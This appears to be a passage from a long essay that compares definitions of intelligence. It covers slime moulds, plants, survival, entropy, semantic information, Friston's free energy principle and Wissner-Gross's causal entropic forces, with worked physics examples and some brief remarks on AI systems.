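Slime moulds normally avoid salt, but in experiments they have learned to cross a salty bridge to reach food. Levin describes this memory as very direct, since the organism stores the salt itself in its body. *Decision-making without a brain* reports that slime moulds can also solve the two-armed bandit problem, in which the chooser must learn by trial which of two options gives the better reward, while using as few tries as possible on the worse one. Researchers had previously shown this level of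 problem-solving only in organisms with brains.

There is evidence that slime moulds can predict events, though not from the maze or the Tokyo network. In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed them to cold, dry air three times at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed down each time, and many slowed again when a fourth spell was due, although the air stayed warm.

### The dispute over plants

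In 2006 researchers proposed a field called "plant neurobiology". They noted that plants send electrical signals over long distances and transport the growth hormone auxin somewhat as nerve cells transport signalling chemicals. The next year Amedeo Alpi and 35 other plant scientists replied that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, and that borrowing the vocabulary of neurobiology added confusion rather than understanding. In *Plant intelligence dux*, Trewavas replies to his critics that people see nature "through animal-tinted glasses" and overlook plant behaviour because it is slow.

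These positions conflict less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Plants have no neurons, but Stenhouse's definition doesn't require a nervous system. A plant could also meet his definition without having anything like a mind. *Debunking a myth* criticizes supporters for often using the same arguments for plant intelligence and plant consciousness, and it is right that consciousness needs separate evidence.

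Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, concludes that the controversy comes from different concepts rather than conflicting observations. That is true of the knotweed, since nobody disputes that its roots grow, but observations do conflict on whether plants learn by association. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to treat a flow of air as a sign of where light would appear, and grew towards it. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and with observers who didn't know which group each plant was in, and found no such effect.

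Critics of biological definitions also argue that they confuse solutions found by natural selection with solutions found by the individual. For example, shorter days in autumn cause the snowshoe hare to turn white. The white coat usually hides it from predators, but the hare turns white even in a winter without snow, when the coat makes it stand out. The change of coat is adaptive and happens within the hare's lifetime, but the hare has not worked anything out. Rosciglione accepts the distinction and says that a process is not cognitive just because it is adaptive. She would reserve "intelligence" for flexible problem-solving by an organism that can respond in more than one way.

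One way to separate the two is to give an organism a problem its ancestors never faced. Levin and Resnik's best example is the planarian, a small flatworm that can regrow its head. A planarian's head disintegrates when researchers put the worm in a barium solution. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, and a handful of their genes become more active. Natural selection can't have prepared them for this specific poison. It may have given them a general stress response that happens to work against barium, so the result alone doesn't show that their cells searched for a solution. But it is much better evidence of problem-solving than the hare's coat, and Levin and Resnik accept that natural selection alone explains many adaptations.

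### Intelligence as the ability to survive

In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) writes, "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive." He considers an inflexible instinct no less intelligent than reasoning if it serves the organism, and he admits that his definition makes every living thing intelligent by tautology. Trewavas comes close to this view when he treats plants' dominance on Earth as a good measure of their "intelligent capability".

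The definition ranks bacteria far above people. The figures here come from *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), which treats intelligence and survival as separate. Cyanobacteria have existed for about 3 billion years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and could shelter in burrows or water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards.

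Klotz's comparison is uneven because it sets whole lineages, each containing many species, against a single species. Humans, like cyanobacteria, descend from an unbroken line of survivors going back nearly 4 billion years. But a fairer comparison would not justify Bruiger's definition. Klotz asks whether general intelligence helps a species to last, and there would be nothing to investigate if intelligence simply were the ability to survive. The evidence on that question is mixed. Birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period, while mammals with large brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. The definition also does not specify whether the individual or the species must survive, and a large brain may help a mammal survive while making its species more likely to go extinct.

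So the long life of bacteria is a good reason to reject the definition, but whether it also lowers the value of intelligence is a separate question. Klotz argues persuasively that 300,000 years is too short to show that general intelligence helps a species persist. He also suggests that it may do net harm, because it is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of its own species. Cyanobacteria, his own example of success, make this doubtful. They filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time, and many geologists suspect that this set off an ice age severe enough to endanger the cyanobacteria too. Klotz also grants that intelligence may be worth having for other reasons, such as understanding and beauty, and that a sufficiently intelligent species might be able to deflect an asteroid.

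Klotz extends his argument to AI and concludes that even a well-aligned general intelligence could endanger itself and others. Whether or not he is right, a short-lived species can do great harm to a long-lived one. Steller's sea cow, for example, belonged to a group of mammals that had lived in the sea for tens of millions of years. Europeans discovered it in 1741, and hunters wiped it out within 30 years.

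### The six test cases

| | Stenhouse: adaptive behaviour that varies within a lifetime | Levin and Resnik: the same goal by different means | Bruiger: ability to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, barely | No |
| Hurricane | No | No | For a few days |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes, for small goals | Very high |
| Slime mould | Yes | Yes, for slightly larger goals | Very high |
| Lookup table | No | Yes, wherever it has entries | No |
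| Language-model agent | Only if "adaptive" includes success at any task | Yes, for goals of many sizes | Low |

A hurricane keeps itself going for days, so the survival definition excludes it only if it also requires the system to be alive. Levin and Resnik don't need that requirement to exclude it because, like Dennett, they attribute a goal only where doing so is useful. A forecaster who assumed that a hurricane wanted warm water would predict its path less accurately than one who used the physics of wind and pressure.

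Stenhouse's definition separates the organisms from the other cases, but mainly because it ties intelligence to the individual's own survival. It counts a knotweed that grows more root as intelligent, but not a language-model agent that finds three different ways to fix a program. Levin and Resnik's definition includes both, along with the thermostat and the lookup table. The table qualifies because it can lead a conversation to the same conclusion by many routes, though someone would have had to store each route.

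The agent's light cone depends on what its users ask for. If someone asks it to correct a spelling mistake, its goal covers one file for a few seconds. If someone gives the same model a bank account and tells it to run a company, its goal may cover suppliers on several continents for years.

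## Resisting entropy: what it means and why it is not enough

Bruiger's definition of intelligence as the ability to survive has a counterpart in physics. Living things stay orderly while most of the matter around them decays, so some writers describe life, and by extension intelligence, as resistance to entropy. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger did much to popularize the idea through his lectures on physics and biology, which he gave in Dublin in 1943 and published in 1944.

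### Schrödinger's negative entropy

In *What is Life?*, Schrödinger (1944) argued that food keeps an adult alive by letting the body get rid of entropy. He reasoned that every process in the body produces entropy, which would eventually kill the organism if it built up. In his words, "What an organism feeds upon is negative entropy." He thought food's essential contribution couldn't be matter as such, because one atom of nitrogen is as good as another, or energy, because an adult's body contains about as much of it one day as the next.

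Other physicists objected, and Schrödinger replied in a note to the chapter. He said that if he had been writing only for them, he would have discussed free energy instead. He had avoided the term because he expected ordinary readers to take it as another word for energy. He also withdrew his joke about the menus. Francis Simon had pointed out that the argument could not explain why people need food rather than charcoal. A lump of coal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also highly ordered in the physicist's sense, but nobody can live on it. Schrödinger conceded that the energy in food matters, partly because it replaces the heat that the body gives off. He added that the body must give off heat to dispose of its surplus entropy.

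Nicholson (2025), in *What Is Life? Revisited*, lists negative entropy among three often misunderstood slogans from Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*. An organism moves entropy into its surroundings and adds to the total, but a common mistake is to think that it lowers entropy overall. Sugar can sit in a cupboard for years, while a person who eats it can turn it into carbon dioxide, water and heat within hours. In this respect life speeds up the growth of entropy. Moroz and Chong (2026), in *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems*, describe evolution as a similar process in which cells, multicellular organisms and societies each dissipate free energy faster and from new sources.

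"Life resists entropy" and "life accelerates entropy" can both be true, because the first describes the organism and the second describes the organism plus its surroundings. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) gives an example from a model of a self-organising structure in an electrical circuit. Late in its development, the structure dissipates less and less power, while the circuit as a whole dissipates more and more. Anyone who claims that a system maximises or minimises entropy therefore has to say whether they mean the system alone or the system plus its surroundings.

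### Why the rate of export can't measure intelligence

A resting person gives off heat at about 100 watts. At a temperature near 300 kelvin, the entropy this adds to the surroundings each second is:

100 joules per second / 300 kelvin ≈ 0.33 joules per kelvin per second

A 100-watt electric heater in the same room exports entropy at the same rate. A person who is asleep or in a coma exports it at roughly that rate too. A data centre that draws 7 megawatts exports entropy 70,000 times as fast as the heater, whether its chips are proving theorems or repeatedly adding one to a counter and resetting it.

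The amount of order in a system is no better as a measure of intelligence. A frozen mouse has less thermodynamic entropy than it had when alive, because cooling reduces the number of arrangements available to its molecules. A perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost none. If lower entropy meant greater intelligence, both would be more intelligent than the living mouse.

### From "life resists entropy" to "intelligence resists entropy"

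A more careful argument gives entropy a less direct role. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) presents a recent version in five steps.

1. Living things persist by keeping their internal entropy low.
2. Doing this amounts to minimising variational free energy, a statistical quantity that bounds how surprising an observation is under a model. This step comes from a theory called the free energy principle.
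3. To minimise variational free energy over time, an organism has to learn a model of its surroundings, act so that its observations fit the model, and look for observations that would improve the model.
4. A system that does these things is intelligent.
5. Intelligence is therefore a consequence of keeping internal entropy low.

The first step is true of the thermodynamic entropy of a body, but the second is about the Shannon entropy of a model. As the pack of cards example showed, these can change independently, so the argument needs the free energy principle to connect them and is only as strong as that theory. The fourth step is reasonable, and by most of the earlier definitions a system that learns, acts and explores has some intelligence. But this step doesn't depend on entropy. Learning, acting and exploring make the system intelligent, and the first two steps only explain why organisms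 do them.

Erden concludes that intelligence follows from minimising entropy, and accepts that this blurs the line between intelligence and life. The popular slogan that intelligence *is* resisting entropy is a stronger claim, and it doesn't follow even if all five steps are sound. Chess players need to breathe to play, but breathing is not skill at chess. The slogan would be justified only if everything that keeps its entropy low also learned, acted and explored, and some simple physical systems keep theirs low without doing so.

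### A hurricane and a block of ice

The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied what he called dissipative structures, which are patterns that exist only while energy flows through them. *Dissipative Learning* lists his four conditions for such a structure. The system has to exchange energy or matter with its surroundings, be far from equilibrium, contain feedback that amplifies small fluctuations, and export entropy. Organisms meet all four conditions, and so do hurricanes, where the feedback comes from rising moist air that draws in more moist air behind it. Hurricanes resist entropy as literally as bacteria do, but they don't learn.

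A crystal creates order as it forms and can then keep it without any further supply of free energy. When a kilogram of water freezes, it gives off 334,000 joules at 273 kelvin, so its entropy falls by about 1,200 joules per kelvin, roughly the amount a resting person exports in an hour. The ice keeps this order as long as it stays cold. Requiring the system to be far from equilibrium, as Prigogine did, would exclude crystals, but the hurricane would still qualify.

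Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, makes the same objection, using crystals, hurricanes and flames as examples. He concludes that a thermodynamic definition of intelligence needs a filter that separates useful internal structure from order in general.

### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter can come to look adapted to its surroundings without natural selection. If he is right, a hurricane and an organism may differ less than they seem to. Suppose some particles float in a liquid while an outside force shakes them at a steady rhythm. The particles keep falling into new arrangements, and some arrangements absorb more energy from the shaking than others, just as a child's swing absorbs more energy from pushes that match its rhythm. The extra energy can carry the particles over a barrier into an arrangement they would almost never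 reach otherwise. They then lose the energy to the liquid as heat, so it isn't available to carry them back. After many such steps, the particles may settle into arrangements that look designed for that rhythm. England calls this a "hypothesized mechanism" in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*.

The argument starts from an exact result. The probability that particles take a particular path, divided by the probability that they take it in reverse, is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released along the way. If the heat is 10 kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) uses this to compare two possible outcomes for a system under an outside force. An outcome is more likely if it includes more microscopic arrangements, if the barriers on the way to it are lower, if reaching it releases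 more heat on average, or if the amount of heat varies less. Each of these holds only when the other three are equal, which they seldom are in a real material.

Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, explains why the idea remains controversial. The exact result compares a path with its reverse, and doesn't show that the system will prefer that path to a different one. Marsh also cites a simulation of simple chemistry by Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England, in which the system ended up in states that absorbed *less* energy than earlier ones. This counts against the popular version, in which matter evolves to absorb and dissipate as much energy as it can, but is compatible with England's own claim, which concerns how much energy the system absorbed on its way to a state. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) similarly describes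 a quantum model that can organise itself best without consuming the most work.

Living things do not always work better when they dissipate more energy. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, studied a model of kinesin, a protein that drags cargo through cells using ATP as fuel. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre, the motor dissipated more, but its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimoles per litre and then fell. In their model of a chemical clock, the ticks were most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

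*The world beyond physics* (2022) calls England's picture elegant but leaves open whether real organisms behave that way, and *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis. Whether it is true matters less for defining intelligence than for explaining the origin of life. Perunov and his co-authors point out that structures formed this way can accumulate information about the force that shaped them. But a riverbed also carries information about past floods without using it, so carrying such information is not enough to make something intelligent.

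### What a demon can do with one bit

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, that guards a door between two containers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow molecules through in the other, so one container becomes hot and the other cold without any work. The demon creates order, as a hurricane does, but it does so by observing each molecule and responding to what it observes.

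In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a single molecule in a box at a constant temperature T.

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It finds out which half the molecule is in, which is one bit of information.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the weight rises as the molecule pushes the partition into the empty half.
4. The molecule expands from half the box to the whole box, taking in heat from the surroundings and doing work of at most kT ln 2.

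One bit therefore allows at most one Landauer unit (kT ln 2) of work. If the demon's detector is right nine times out of ten, each reading provides 0.53 bits, so the demon can get at most 0.53 units of work on average. This doesn't violate the second law, which forbids turning heat into work with no other effect, because the demon's memory still holds the bit. To keep running the engine indefinitely, the demon has to erase the bit, and by Landauer's limit that takes at least as much work as the bit allowed it to extract, so it gains no net work.

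One bit about where food is can yield far more energy than it would at this exchange rate, because the energy comes from the food. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) gives the example of a hamburger containing a million joules, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. A system that has time to visit only one of them will miss half a million joules on average if it has to guess. Getting the bit that specifies the location takes as little as 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, about 10^26 times less. Szilard's limit applies to work done using only information and heat at a single temperature, so it doesn't limit what an intelligent system can achieve with a given amount of information about the world.

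### The cost of remembering the wrong things

The demon acts on what is true now, but organisms also have to prepare for what comes next. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, found a link between prediction and wasted energy. They consider a system that responds to a changing signal, as a protein might respond to the concentration of a chemical. The system's memory, I_mem, is the number of bits that its present state carries about the present signal. Its predictive power, I_pred, is the number of bits that the same state carries about the next signal. Over any period, with both quantities added up over all the steps:

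W_diss ≥ kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

W_diss is the average work that the system wastes. The difference in brackets is memory that doesn't help to predict the signal. Still and colleagues call this memory "useless nostalgia". During each change of the signal, the waste equals the value of the nostalgia. The total waste can be larger, because the system can waste more energy as it settles after each change.

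Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 and the system copies it perfectly, so its memory is one bit. If each new signal is a fair coin toss, the copy carries no information about the next signal, and the system wastes at least one Landauer unit per step. If the signal repeats nine times out of ten, the copy carries 0.53 bits about the next signal, and the minimum waste falls to 0.47 units. If the signal never changes, the minimum is zero.

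Still and colleagues conclude that a system with memory must be predictive to work at the highest energy efficiency. This connects thermodynamics to something that resembles intelligence, in single molecules as well as brains. But a system with no memory, such as a rock, also avoids nostalgia, so the result does not show that physics pushes matter towards intelligence. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) tries to show that it does by combining the result with England's idea of dissipative adaptation, so its conclusion is as uncertain as that idea.

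Wasting little energy is also different from predicting well. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) describes chemical sensors that predict a signal best when they respond slowly enough to retain some information about its past, and these sensors dissipate energy. This information helps because it can show whether the signal is rising or falling, which the present level alone can't.

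According to *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017), the derivation also requires that the system's free energy fall as the system settles after each change. Still and colleagues assume, too, that the system has no effect on the signal. This suits a sensor but not an animal, which changes what it will sense next whenever it moves. The inequality also counts prediction of any part of the signal equally. A bacterium that perfectly tracked a harmless flicker in the light would waste little energy on the flicker, but it would still starve.

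### Semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose defining semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that is causally necessary for it to continue existing. To measure it, a scientist scrambles the correlations between many copies of the system and their surroundings, then checks whether the copies survive for less time.

If we move rocks from one field to another at random, they will be no more likely to have crumbled a year later. If we move hurricanes around the summer Caribbean, they will be in much the same condition an hour later, as long as each still has warm water below and cool air above. So rocks and hurricanes have little or no semantic information. But if we take birds that have hidden food for the winter and move them between forests at random, more of them will die, because the memories that were helping to keep them alive now describe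 the wrong forest.

The exact definition needs a measure of how well a system is surviving, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its viability. They use the negative Shannon entropy of the system's possible states. A living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements open to its atoms, so a system whose state is very uncertain is almost certainly dead. They cite an estimate that, for *E. coli*, the possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by a factor of 2^46,000,000.

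Their worked example has five places in a row, with food in one chosen at random. An agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is. At each step it moves towards the food, and it eats if the food is no more than one place away. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

| Location of food | Probability | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | Move left |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 3/5 | Nothing, since the food is within reach |
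| 5 | 1/5 | Move right |

The agent holds log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the location of the food. But it would survive equally well if it couldn't tell places 2, 3 and 4 apart. It needs to distinguish only the three rows of the table to maintain its viability. Their probabilities are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which give a Shannon entropy of 1.37 bits. The agent therefore has 1.37 bits of semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits are meaningless to it.

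Kolchinsky and Wolpert then scrambled all 2.32 bits, so that agents headed for places chosen without regard to the food. After five steps the entropy of the agents' state was 22.1 bits higher than with correct information, because more of them had died and a dead agent can be in a huge number of arrangements. That difference measures the information's value, and it is about 9.5 times the minimum of 2.32 Landauer units of energy needed to acquire the information. Information can also have a negative value. A mutant bacterium that sensed food correctly and swam away from it would live longer if someone scrambled its senses.

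The bird has its information in memory from the start, but *E. coli* has to keep collecting it. For cases like this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the flow of information into the system at every step. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies this method to a computer model of a bacterium, which needs only part of the information in its surroundings to stay alive. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated a forager that steers towards food when it senses some nearby. They added random errors to its sense of direction at 200 levels of severity, with 10,000 runs at each level. Small errors had almost no effect on how long the forager lived, because it still passed close enough to the food to collect it. Beyond a critical level of error, its expected lifetime fell steeply.

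### Does this supply what order lacks?

Semantic information distinguishes *E. coli* from a hurricane without reference to neurons. The rate of entropy export and the amount of order cannot distinguish them. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, argue that using semantic information is one of the most distinctive features of life, and note that hurricanes may stay far from equilibrium without any.

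The test is less objective than it first appears. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, say that viability emerges from the system's own behaviour and isn't imposed from outside. In 2018 Kolchinsky and Wolpert said that the scientist chooses it, which seems closer to the truth. They chose low entropy, which can't distinguish a human who stays alive from one who turns into a rhinoceros. Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime instead. The scientist also picks the timescale and the range of surroundings. If we included storms that had drifted over land, swapping places would kill some strong hurricanes, and the measure might count a storm as having information merely because it was above warm water. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the choices that give the system the most semantic information. That would be less arbitrary, but it might also exaggerate how much a hurricane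 has.

A larger problem is that semantic information measures only what a system needs to know to keep existing, while intelligence also includes what it can do with knowledge it doesn't need. Most of what a mathematician knows about prime numbers does nothing to keep her alive, so it counts as meaningless unless she earns her living from it. The thermostat senses the room's temperature, but it scores zero because it would last just as long if its readings were wrong. The giant lookup table could answer any question and would also score zero, because its contents don't affect how long it lasts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that high semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient, and that it could serve to define an autonomous agent. They do not offer it as a definition of intelligence.

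Present-day AI systems fit the measure badly because people keep them in existence. A company stores a language model on its disks, pays for the electricity and replaces broken parts. If someone scrambled the connection between the model and its users, so that each person got a reply meant for another, the replies would be useless but the model would still exist an hour later. On that timescale it has almost no semantic information. Over a year, the company would probably withdraw a model that gave useless replies, so the model's knowledge of what users want would help it persist and would count as semantic information. The model's abilities are the same on both timescales, so a low score is no evidence that a system is weak. Knowledge of how to break into a hospital's computers, for example, would not raise the score unless it helped the system persist.

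A machine's information can also keep someone else alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Scrambling its readings would endanger the patient but not the device. To count such information as useful, we have to judge it against a goal other than the machine's own survival. Djordjevic lets people specify that goal when the system is artificial. His filter can then detect useful knowledge in an artificial pancreas or a language model, but the goal comes from outside the system, as the reward does in Legg and Hutter's measure, and thermodynamics does not determine what it should be.

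## Two theories that derive intelligent behaviour from entropy

Two theories try to derive a system's goal from entropy, so that nobody has to supply one. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free energy principle in 2006. He holds that anything that persists behaves as if it were trying to avoid surprising sensations. In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour could come from a force that pushes a system towards positions with many possible futures.

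### From persistence to low surprise

In slides for the Max Planck UCL Centre, Friston says that a bird differs from a snowflake because it can act to avoid surprises. A snowflake that drifts into warm air melts, but an overheated bird can fly into the shade. The general argument has four steps.

1. A thing that persists stays within a small part of the range of states open to it. A living fish, for example, is nearly always in water.
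2. Its sensations therefore stay within a small range too. The fish nearly always feels wet.
3. The surprise of a sensation is −log₂ of its probability, so rare sensations are more surprising than common ones. The long-run average of surprise is the Shannon entropy of the sensations, which is low if they stay within a small range.
4. An organism can't work out its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can, however, reduce its variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise.

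The formula, simplified from Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, is:

F = E_Q[−log₂ P(s, o)] − H(Q)

Here o is what the organism observes, and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. P(s, o) is the generative model, which gives the probability of each combination of s and o. Q is the organism's current belief about s, H(Q) is the Shannon entropy of that belief, and E_Q is an average weighted by Q.

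Suppose a fish's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being in water, and its skin correctly senses wet or dry nine times out of ten. Its skin now feels dry. Either the fish is in water and its skin is wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or it is out of water and its skin is right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The probability of feeling dry is therefore 0.18, and the surprise is 2.47 bits.

| | Belief that it is in water | Variational free energy |
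|---|---|---|
| Skin feels dry, belief unchanged | 0.90 | 3.00 bits |
| Skin feels dry, belief updated by Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 2.47 bits |
| Fish flops back, skin feels wet, belief updated | 0.99 | 0.29 bits |

Changing its belief lets the fish lower its free energy to the level of the surprise but no further. To lower it more, the fish has to change what it feels by acting. Friston's term for using one quantity for both perception and action is "active inference". An active inference agent chooses between actions by estimating the free energy it would have after each one. The estimate is lower when an action leads to outcomes that the agent's model makes likely, and when the agent would gain information from it.

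The second of these helps answer an old objection, that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. An active inference agent has a reason to switch on the light, because it would learn what is in the room. It would also leave eventually, because its model predicts regular meals, so hunger would surprise it.

That reply shows that the goal comes from the model. The fish returns to the water because wet skin is likely under its model, and with a different model it could follow the same formula up the bank. Evolution supplies the fish's model, while an engineer has to supply a machine's. Kiefer, who works on the theory, accepts that in computer models these built-in expectations function much like a deliberately chosen reward. So the free energy principle describes how to pursue a goal that comes from outside the formula.

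### Intelligence as gathering evidence for oneself

The theory also needs a boundary between a system and its surroundings, for which Friston uses a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables between the inside and the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, also knowing the state of the inside doesn't help us predict the outside. The temperature of the air, for example, affects an animal's organs only through its skin. An organism's blanket consists of sensory states, through which the world affects it, and active states, through which it affects the world.

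Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, define intelligence as a system's ability to gather evidence for its generative model of the world it senses. An observation counts as evidence for a model to the extent that the model made it likely, so a system that accumulates evidence keeps its surprise low. They describe intelligence as nested because cells, organs and animals all have boundaries, and they expect advanced AI to be a network of many small intelligences rather than one giant model. The paper comes from VERSES, a company that builds AI on this theory.

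The definition covers organisms and machines, and it links learning, acting and curiosity in one formula. We could use surprise to compare two models of the same observations, but it is a poor way to compare the intelligence of systems that observe different things. A limpet clamped to a rock senses little and is seldom surprised by it. It might score lower on surprise than a physicist, who seeks out experiments she can't predict, but that would not make it more intelligent.

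### Objections to the free energy principle

Variational free energy, measured in bits, is a different quantity from thermodynamic free energy, which is measured in joules. A laptop running the fish's calculation would get 2.47 bits whether its battery was full or nearly flat. An animal needs to keep its variational free energy low while also keeping a good supply of thermodynamic free energy, in the form of sugar and fat. Gottwald and Braun (2020) trace the concept of free energy to nineteenth-century thermodynamics, and find two different notions of it even among present-day models of intelligent agents. In 2021 the philosophers Matteo Colombo and Patricia Palacios argued that the free energy principle borrows assumptions from statistical physics, such as a steady state, that fit real organisms badly.

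Kiefer answers that his argument doesn't depend on the distinction, because it needs only the entropy of observations. This is a good reply if the theory is about perception and action. But Erden's argument from low entropy in the body to intelligence needed the principle to connect thermodynamic entropy with variational free energy, and a theory about the entropy of observations doesn't make that connection.

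Another objection is that a Markov blanket need not be a physical boundary. In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues pointed out that Markov blankets come from statistics, where they are features of a model. In a simple weather model that predicts tomorrow from today alone, today's weather is a Markov blanket between yesterday and tomorrow, but it is not a boundary in nature like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that getting from a blanket in a model to the real edge of an organism takes assumptions beyond the mathematics. Some defenders reply that the principle is only a way of modelling things. That makes it easier to defend, but what counts as a system, and so what counts as intelligent, then depends partly on the modeller. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar problem, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

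The principle may also apply to too much. Friston and colleagues say that it works at every scale "from rocks to rockstars", and that we can describe everything that exists as engaging in inference. A rock stays within a small range of states, but if it minimises free energy just by lasting, the principle can't explain what brains do that rocks don't. Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that the principle's supporters equivocate between a claim about what any self-organising system must do to exist and a claim about how the brain works. Defenders often compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which also predicts nothing until someone specifies the system. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that a model's success in explaining the brain supports that model and is little evidence about whether everything that persists is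 intelligent.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, object that living things reorganise themselves instead of holding steady. Their main example is psychedelic drugs, which increase the entropy of brain activity and seem to help some patients with depression or addiction. In 2019, Robin Carhart-Harris and Friston had compared the drugs to annealing, in which a smith heats metal so that its atoms can settle into a better arrangement as it cools. On their account, the drugs temporarily loosen rigid beliefs, and the brain ends up with a simpler model and lower free energy. Chollat-Namy and Montévil answer that this only moves the goal up a level. The higher level would itself become rigid unless a still higher one loosened it, and so on without end.

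The drug case is weaker than it looks, because the entropy of brain signals is a different quantity from the surprise of sensations, and one can rise without the other. Chollat-Namy and Montévil make a better argument about possibilities. Calculating a surprise requires a list of possible states with a probability for each, and they argue that evolution and development create possibilities nobody could have listed beforehand. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly leaves nearly all its usual states behind. A defender can reply that the caterpillar expects its whole life cycle, but for a species that is still evolving, we would know the expected states only after seeing what it did.

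They would rather start from what theoretical biologists call the closure of constraints, in which each part of an organism maintains conditions that other parts need. For example, a cell's membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes help build the membrane. The philosopher Kathryn Nave, the guest on Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, also prefers this approach. Closure of constraints separates a cell from a rock more clearly than low surprise does, but it describes self-maintenance, and a system can maintain itself without being very intelligent.

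### A force towards open futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, count something else: the paths that a system could take over a coming period τ, instead of the arrangements it could be in now. Their force is:

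F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

S_c is the entropy of the possible paths from the present state X, and ∇S_c points in the direction where that entropy rises fastest. T_c sets the strength of the force and has the units of a temperature, though it can't be measured with a thermometer.

Suppose a walker in a corridor of five squares steps left or right with equal probability, except at either end, where it has to turn back. Over two steps, the entropy of its path is 1 bit if it starts on an end square, 1.5 bits if it starts on a square next to an end, and 2 bits if it starts in the middle. A causal entropic force would push the walker towards the middle.

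In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, because an upright pole can reach any other angle with little effort. In the tool-use simulation, a small disc was stuck inside a tube too narrow for a large disc to enter. The large disc freed it by knocking another small disc into the tube. In a fourth simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach.

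Wissner-Gross and Freer's design choices helped produce these outcomes, although they did not program them as goals. They applied the force to the cart but not the pole, and to the large disc but not the tool, while counting the possible paths of every object. A disc stuck in a tube has few paths, so freeing it raised the total. The calculation used the system's true dynamics, which in effect gave the cart a perfect model of its pole. Interesting behaviour also appeared only with suitable settings. For the cart, the force had to be strong enough to lift the pole, and the period τ had to be longer than the pole took to swing through a semicircle. In the string puzzle, they chose the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone.

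Wissner-Gross has since turned the idea into a definition, "Intelligence acts as to maximize future freedom of action", quoted in a book review in Technology and Society. The review suggests that gravity might be a form of intelligence, because it forms stars and so makes life possible. If the definition allows gravity to count as intelligence, it also allows hurricanes to count.

### Make-believe physics and missing forces

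Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013), in *The New Yorker*, called the physics "make-believe", because a real gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box and no physical law makes an unaided cart balance a pole. They also thought that Wissner-Gross and Freer had picked cases that suited the theory. Apes offered a choice between grapes and cucumbers take the grapes right away rather than keep both options open. People deliberately give up options when they marry, and that doesn't make them unintelligent. A defender could say that marriage opens other options, such as raising children together. Marcus and Davis anticipated this kind of answer and objected that the theory would then need a new account of what counts as an option in each situation.

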